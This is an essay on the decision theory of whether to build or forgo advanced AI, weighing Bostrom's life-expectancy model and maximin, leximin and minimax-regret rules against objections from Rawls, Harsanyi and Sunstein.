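Even limited concern for future generations justifies a much longer wait before launch. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, people who care only about the length of their own lives should launch after eight months, when the risk is still about 19 per cent. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 11 years, when the risk would be about 6 per cent.

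Existing people also want things for themselves and their families that a count of healthy years leaves out. Parents want their children to outlive them, and many people would prefer a world they can understand to one that superintelligence has transformed. Bostrom thinks the effects of concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, because grandparents who want to wait for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. His argument does not cover the wish for humanity to continue, which is Häggström's main concern. Häggström expects that most people would find it outrageous to accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

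The comparison with surgery also leaves out the patient's consent. A seriously ill person can choose an operation without endangering healthy people, but superintelligence would impose the same gamble on everyone, including young people with much more to lose. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds it. He does not demand that everyone agree, which would amount to a ban.

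One criticism starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that x could stand for the expected share of the population that AI kills. A launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each would then pass his simplest test, because it would give an average of 42 years per person, yet hardly anyone would approve of it. A defender could reply that equality matters too, but would then have to explain why a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is more acceptable, when each person's prospects are the same in both cases.

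The benefits might also go to only a few people. If one person in a hundred received 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, average life expectancy would be about 54 years, and the acceptable risk would fall to 25 per cent. Other critics fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent domination by whoever controlled superintelligence. If failure meant living 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after success would be good, the acceptable risk would be about 49 per cent.

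Critics also object that Bostrom treats longer lives without superintelligence as a side case and does not estimate how likely they are. They suggest that lives could be extended through medical research, more capable human scientists, or cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agrees that progress in these areas would justify waiting longer, but replies that longevity research has been slow and that very few people have signed up for cryonics, even though existing methods might already work.

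These objections weaken the 97 per cent figure much more than the general point that waiting leads to deaths. Even if they are all correct, a ban lasting centuries could still be a grave loss to people alive today, provided that AI could have given them much longer lives and nothing else would.

Jones, Growiec and Prettner, and Bostrom all weight outcomes by probability. Bostrom's calculation favours superintelligence even at a risk of just under 97 per cent, because a small chance of living 1,400 years averages out to more than 40 years. The calculation does not imply that dying immediately is better than living for another 40 years. If AI kills everyone, people alive today lose those years, whereas if technology stagnates at a comfortable level, most of them would live out ordinary lives. None of these models shows that stagnation is worse than the worst outcome of building AI.

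## What maximin says about the choice

Unlike the models of Jones and Bostrom, maximin ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcome of each option. Anyone who uses it to argue for building advanced AI therefore has to show that the worst outcome of forgoing AI is worse than the worst outcome of building it.

If v(a, s) is the value of choosing option a when the circumstances turn out to be s, the worst that option a can bring is

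m(a) = the lowest v(a, s) for any possible s

Maximin picks whichever option has the highest m(a), building advanced AI or forgoing it. The scores follow the longtermists' comparison, with extinction at 0, a plateau of 100,000 comfortable years at 1, and the best future at a billion.

### If the plateau is safe

Suppose that a world without advanced AI is certain to reach the comfortable plateau.

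| | AI would go wrong | AI would go well |
|---|---|---|
| Build advanced AI | Extinction (0) | Best future (1,000,000,000) |
| Forgo advanced AI | Plateau (1) | Plateau (1) |

The worst outcome of building is 0 and the worst outcome of forgoing is 1, so forgoing AI is the maximin choice. It would still be the maximin choice if the plateau were worth a trillionth of the best future, or if the chance of an AI catastrophe were one in a million. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that people can use maximin as long as they can rank the outcomes, even if they don't know how much better one is than another.

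Under these assumptions, maximin also favors keeping a ban in place forever, which would bring about the permanent stagnation that these longtermists fear. Any plan that ends in building AI can end in extinction, however much safety research comes first. A thousand comfortable years followed by extinction would be worth a hundredth of the full plateau, so waiting and then building ranks above building now but below never building.

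In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) recognizes that following maximin leads to strange choices when the possible gains are very large. In his example, one option yields either 0 or n, and the other yields either 1/n or 1. Maximin always favors the second option, because 1/n is more than 0. When n is 2, this guarantees at least 1/2 but gives up the chance of 2. When n is about 31,600, the largest possible amount is a billion times the guaranteed amount, the same ratio as between the best future and the plateau. Rawls accepts that for large enough n, following the rule would be irrational. He replies that his theory of justice does not apply to such abstract possibilities, which he thinks cannot arise in real cases. However, the choice in the longtermists' comparison looks very much like the kind he excludes.

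Rawls's series differs from this choice because its guaranteed amount shrinks to almost nothing. The plateau is tiny only relative to the best future, and it would still contain about 10 trillion lives. A person can therefore reject maximin when the guarantee is a thousandth of a dollar and still hesitate to gamble with those lives.

The ranking also depends on ethics. On a critical-level view that sets the critical level above the welfare of today's average life, the plateau is worse than extinction, a ranking few people would accept, and maximin favors building AI.

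### If the plateau can end in extinction

Humanity could also go extinct without advanced AI, perhaps as early as next year. The worst outcome of forgoing AI is then worth 0, the same as the worst outcome of building it, so maximin ranks the two options equally.

The legal scholar Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, finds the same problem in pandemic policy. Every policy leaves some chance of the worst pandemic, so maximin gives an official no guidance about which to choose. He also uses AI as an example of a technology that carries catastrophic risks whether we develop it or forgo it, because it might destroy humanity or cure terrible diseases.

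Leximin is supposed to break such ties. Under this rule, we list each option's outcomes from worst to best and compare them in order until two differ. Suppose that AI would either work or fail, and that without advanced AI, a war either would or would not kill everyone. Suppose also that working AI would prevent the war.

| | AI fails, war | AI fails, no war | AI works, war | AI works, no war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
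| Build | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Forgo | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

From worst to best, building gives 0, 0, a billion and a billion, while forgoing gives 0, 0, 1 and 1. The two worst outcomes are the same for both options, and the third is better for building. Building AI is therefore the better choice under leximin.

Suppose someone divides "AI fails" into two possibilities, one where the system pursues its own goals and one where terrorists misuse it. The table then has six columns. Building AI ends in extinction in four of them and forgoing it in three, so forgoing AI is the better choice under leximin. If someone instead divides "war" into a nuclear war and a pandemic, the counts are reversed and building AI is the better choice.

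Leximin favours whichever option has fewer columns ending in extinction. It is a poor guide here because the number of columns depends on how finely someone describes the dangers, not on how likely they are. Picking the option that makes extinction less likely would be a more sensible way to break the tie, but this requires the probabilities that maximin was meant to do without.

### If one option can end worse than extinction

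On the same scale, 100,000 years of miserable tyranny on Earth might score −1, and suffering throughout the reachable universe could score as low as −1 billion. The table shows what maximin recommends when outcomes like these are possible.

| Worst outcome of building AI | Worst outcome of forgoing AI | Maximin says |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction (0) | Tyranny on Earth (−1) | Build |
| Vast suffering (−1,000,000,000) | Extinction (0) | Forgo |
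| Vast suffering (−1,000,000,000) | Tyranny on Earth (−1) | Forgo |

Maximin can favour building AI only if forgoing it could lead to something worse than anything AI could cause. This is hard to defend, because a government with advanced AI could impose the same tyranny on Earth as one without it. A maximin argument for building AI would need to show that some kind of misery could occur only in a world without AI.

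Outcomes about as bad as extinction matter too. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes a future in which AI systems compete with people for resources and leave them with such poor lives that the result is on a par with extinction. If someone thinks that future is even slightly worse than extinction, it becomes the worst outcome of building AI, unless something worse is possible. If the worst outcome of forgoing AI is extinction, maximin then favours forgoing it.

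All of this assumes that a decision to forgo AI would succeed. If a secret programme could break the ban, everything that can go wrong with AI could also happen after humanity decided not to build it. The worst outcomes of building AI and forgoing it would then be equally bad again.

### If only one country abstains

A single country that gives up advanced AI cannot guarantee its own survival, because another country's AI could still kill everyone. If it builds AI, either its own system or a foreign one could kill everyone. Extinction is a possible outcome of both choices, so maximin does not require the country to abstain.

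Abstaining might slow an arms race, or let the country persuade others to be more careful. These effects would make extinction less likely without making it impossible, so maximin gives them no weight. Even if citizens consider permanent foreign rule worse than extinction, the danger of conquest doesn't necessarily break the tie, because a country can also lose the race after joining it.

The same problem affects a government deciding whether to sign a treaty banning advanced AI. Other governments might refuse to sign, or might sign and cheat, so signing can also end in extinction. Maximin clearly favors forgoing AI only if humanity chooses as a whole, the ban is certain to hold, and the plateau is safe.

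### What "almost as bad as extinction" changes

*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, the essay behind this comparison, treats the moral losses from extinction and stagnation as roughly similar in terms of lost potential. That similarity makes no difference under maximin, which compares only which worst case is less bad. If stagnation is even slightly less bad than extinction, maximin favors forgoing advanced AI.

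Minimax regret does take lost potential into account. An option's regret is the difference between the value of its outcome and the value of the best outcome available in the same circumstances. If AI would go well, forgoing it has a regret of 999,999,999 and building it has none. If AI would go wrong, building it has a regret of 1, the value of the lost plateau, and forgoing it has none. Building has the smaller maximum regret, so it is the minimax-regret choice. If the plateau is safe, forgoing AI minimizes the maximum regret only when the plateau's value is more than halfway from extinction to the best future.

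Expected value also accounts for the lost potential, but it uses the probability of each outcome. Minimax regret needs no probabilities, though it does require an estimate of how much better one outcome is than another, which is very uncertain for the far future.

Philosophers and economists disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret is more cautious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret for precaution because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Sven Ove Hansson replies that precaution means avoiding the worst cases, as maximin does. Longtermists who worry most about lost potential have better reason to use minimax regret or expected value than to use maximin.

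### When maximin is reasonable

Rawls does not recommend maximin for uncertain choices in general. Drawing on the economist William Fellner, he lists three features of a situation that make the rule plausible:

- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The person choosing cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes that the person can hardly accept.

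The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions in 2006. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) recounts Gardiner's example of a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. The second gamble seems wise, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot.

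Gardiner calls his version the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. He adds that the threats must be realistic, so that people need not guard against every disaster they can imagine. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes his claim that the principle matches people's intuitions about the main environmental cases. It proposes a handful of precautionary practices from navigation as a better match, and argues that these practices cannot be compared on a single scale of strength.

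**Unknown probabilities.** The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Sunstein asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and sees no good basis for an answer. He also thinks that most people cannot sensibly say how likely it is that at least 100 million people will be alive in 10,000 years. The annual danger on a plateau is just as hard to estimate, so the condition applies to some extent to both options.

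Phillips-Robins rejects the idea that policymakers can face uncertainty of this kind. A person can refuse to bet on a strange event, but an official has to choose a policy, even if that policy is to do nothing, and the choice implies some view of the odds. Sunstein replies that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about traffic and strangers, and that probabilities inferred this way may not be trustworthy.

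The condition is only partly met for AI. Acting as if the risk were 10 per cent does not show that 10 per cent is a good estimate. But people do know something about the dangers of AI. Sunstein calls the intermediate case "bounded uncertainty", in which people can give a range but no probabilities within it. He thinks complete uncertainty is fairly rare in regulation. A range might still be too wide to settle the choice, because someone who would refuse to build AI at a risk of 50 per cent could find it attractive at 1 per cent.

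The argument about stagnation is strongest against the condition that the chooser has little interest in gains above the minimum. A longtermist who thinks the best future is a billion times as valuable as the plateau cares a great deal about such gains. So might a dying person whose only hope of a cure is advanced AI. In Bostrom's life-expectancy model, healthy people could also gain a lot, though how much depends on how they value very long lives.

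Gardiner thought climate policy met the condition because cutting emissions would have manageable costs, especially compared with the damage it could prevent. Sunstein doubts this even for climate change, since higher energy prices could increase poverty and unemployment. How much people would lose by forgoing advanced AI depends on what they can achieve without it. If ordinary research could still cure most diseases, they might not mind missing the rest. If it could not, the guaranteed minimum would include many early deaths that AI might have prevented.

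Mill and others who would welcome an end to economic growth come closer to meeting the condition, provided the plateau has good medicine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the guaranteed minimum has to be acceptable to the people choosing. Many of them could accept a comfortable, stable plateau. But Rawls also means a minimum that a person can be sure of, and a plateau that could end in nuclear war does not provide one.

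**Unacceptable outcomes.** Human extinction is plainly unacceptable. This condition supports maximin most clearly when only the rejected option can lead to extinction. If both options can, rejecting AI does not rule extinction out. It may still make extinction less likely, but that argument relies on probabilities.

Considering only realistic threats could break the tie between the two options. Suppose officials ignore any threat with a probability below 1 per cent. If AI carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and the plateau carries 0.8 per cent over the next century, only the AI threat counts. Under maximin, officials should then forgo AI. But if the risk per century stays the same, the plateau's risk over 1,000 years is nearly 8 per cent, which is above the threshold, so the tie returns.

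Vredenburgh describes a similar problem for precautionary principles that apply only above some level of risk. Each slightly more advanced AI system may add very little danger, while the whole series adds a lot. Judging one system at a time may therefore give no reason for caution, even if judging the whole series may support a ban. The principle does not determine whether to judge each system or the series. A plateau raises the same problem, because the next year may be very safe and the next thousand years much less so.

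Phillips-Robins objects that any threshold brings back probabilities, and that officials might as well use them to weigh costs and benefits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a possible answer from David Resnik, who judges whether a threat is plausible by criteria such as coherence, precedent and explanatory power. A threat can meet these criteria even if it is very improbable. Nuclear war would probably count as a realistic threat to a plateau on this approach, since the weapons exist and countries have come close to using them, but it is less clear whether it could kill everyone.

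### Harsanyi's objection

Maximin can lead to absurd decisions when people do know the probabilities. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The plane could crash, so the worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death. Under maximin, the New Yorker should stay, however small the chance of a crash and however much better the Chicago job is.

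Harsanyi thinks anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street. He accepts that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable choices, but only when weighing outcomes by their probabilities would lead to much the same choices. When the two rules lead to very different choices, he says, the maximin choice is always unreasonable.

His objection is strong against a permanent ban on AI. If the plateau were safe and researchers reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe to one in a billion, maximin would still forbid building AI. People accept larger risks of death for much smaller benefits. Very few people who worry about AI would want to give up its benefits in that situation.

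The objection is weaker when nobody knows the odds. Economists often say that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose maximin, because choosing it means giving up any possible gain to avoid the slightest chance of a loss. Sunstein calls this a mistake. Risk aversion describes how people respond to probabilities, and in complete uncertainty there are none, so a person who avoids the worst case has not turned down good odds.

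Sunstein concedes that a version of the objection can still work when people know the range within which a probability falls. If the chance of disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, an unqualified maximin rule could require enormous sacrifices to remove a risk that everyone knows is small. Estimates of the danger from AI are far wider and higher than that, so his reply has some force at present. It would have less if researchers learned to measure the risk reliably.

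Rawls's conditions therefore allow a ban based on maximin to end, which the bare rule does not. People could use the rule while the danger was very uncertain and drop it once they had good evidence that AI was safe enough. Sunstein notes that waiting can turn uncertainty into measurable risk, though he warns that delay can also cause serious harm. This reasoning supports a pause much more strongly than giving up AI permanently.

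### Sunstein's two questions

Sunstein suggests that regulators who do not know the probabilities should ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by following maximin. In his example, one option could bring 10 or −5 and another 15 or −6. A regulator following maximin would choose the first because its worst outcome is less bad. If the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial and 15 is much better than 10, the regulator has good reason not to follow maximin. Following it makes more sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death.

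Answering these questions means considering the sizes of the gains and losses, which maximin alone ignores. Sunstein describes the resulting approach as a crude version of cost–benefit analysis without probabilities. This approach works only if people can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

If the plateau is safe, maximin favours forgoing AI. If the plateau can also end in extinction, both options have the same worst case. How much people would lose by forgoing AI depends greatly on what AI could do. Missing a modest rise in income would be a small loss if it meant avoiding extinction, but missing centuries of healthy life might not be.

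Sunstein also warns against forgetting the best cases. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) says that new technologies may offer "miracles", extraordinarily high payoffs whose probability is low or unknown, which he sees as a possible mirror image of worst-case scenarios. A regulator who takes an uncertain catastrophe seriously because of its scale must, to be consistent, do the same for an uncertain cure for ageing. In the 2024 paper, he says that a rule favouring the best possible outcome can even make sense when two options have similar worst cases and one has a far better best case. A longtermist could apply this to AI if a plateau can end in extinction too. But this reasoning shares maximin's weakness of ignoring probabilities, since it would favour building AI even if failure were almost certain.

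Another of Sunstein's examples is a society that faces many possible catastrophes. It can eliminate each one at a high cost but cannot estimate how likely any of them is. If it follows maximin every time, it may become poor and have nothing left for dangers that are nearly certain. A world that banned every technology that could conceivably lead to disaster could stagnate in this way, even if no single ban would have that effect. Someone who uses maximin to defend a ban on AI has to explain why the rule should not also ban much of biology.

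He reports experiments in which most people rejected both maximizing average welfare and doing as much as possible for the worst off. They preferred to maximize the average while guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum. A comparable policy for AI would set a maximum acceptable risk of extinction and allow development once researchers could show that the risk was below it. Such a policy would need at least rough probabilities, but it would not give up every possible benefit to reduce the risk by a final fraction of a per cent.

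Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one worst case is much worse than the other, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and avoiding the worst case does not require giving up too much. In harder cases, he says, no simple rule works and people have to use judgment. When a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable. He includes AI among his examples. Such measures could include strict testing or a temporary halt, and need not include a permanent ban.

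### The worst-off person

Maximin is also a rule of fairness, used to judge social institutions by how well they serve the worst-off person. The maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty is used to judge an option by the worst that could happen. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, says that these are "two very different things".

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. If they follow maximin, each has to consider that they might be the worst-off person, so they choose principles that protect that person.

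For people alive today, the two versions of maximin can lead to opposite choices. An example is a world with only three people: a five-year-old with a fatal disease that only advanced AI could cure in time, a 20-year-old, and an 80-year-old. Without advanced AI, the 20-year-old can expect to live to 75 and the 80-year-old to 89. The table shows how old each would be at death.

| | Sick child | 20-year-old | 80-year-old |
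|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity forgoes AI | 5 | 75 | 89 |
| AI kills everyone | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| AI succeeds | Over 100 | Over 100 | Over 100 |

If humanity forgoes AI, the child is the worst-off person in terms of length of life. Building AI might save the child, who would lose almost nothing if it failed. Someone who considers only the worst-off person therefore has a reason to build AI, even if it would probably kill the other two. This is an extreme version of Bostrom's result that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch.

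The lexical version of the rule compares the worst-off person in each outcome, then the second worst-off if those two tie, and so on. Forgoing AI and extinction are equally bad for the child. The 20-year-old comes next, and lives 55 years longer if humanity forgoes AI. Forgoing AI is therefore better than extinction but worse than success. Someone who then applies maximin to the uncertain outcome of building AI has to assume that it will fail, and so should forgo AI. The lexical comparison has a natural unit here, the person, because describing people differently doesn't change how many there are.

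Harsanyi objects to giving the worst-off person absolute priority. He imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Under Rawls's rule, the doctor would treat the patient with cancer, while Harsanyi would treat the one who could recover fully. Similarly, the interests of one dying child might seem too small a reason to risk the lives of everyone else.

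Rawls designed maximin for the basic institutions of a society, and he gives equal basic liberties priority over economic gains, so he might refuse to apply it to a gamble with everyone's life. The sick child still matters to the choice, because many people are in a similar position. If we forgo AI, they would die of diseases it could have cured, even if life stayed comfortable for others.

If the rule covers everyone who will ever live, it also has the unacceptable implication that quick, painless extinction now would be better than survival. Over 100,000 years, somebody is almost certain to have a worse life than anyone alive today. Extinction would prevent that life and so improve the position of the worst-off person. To avoid this result, anyone who applies maximin to persons has to limit it to people who will exist whatever humanity decides.
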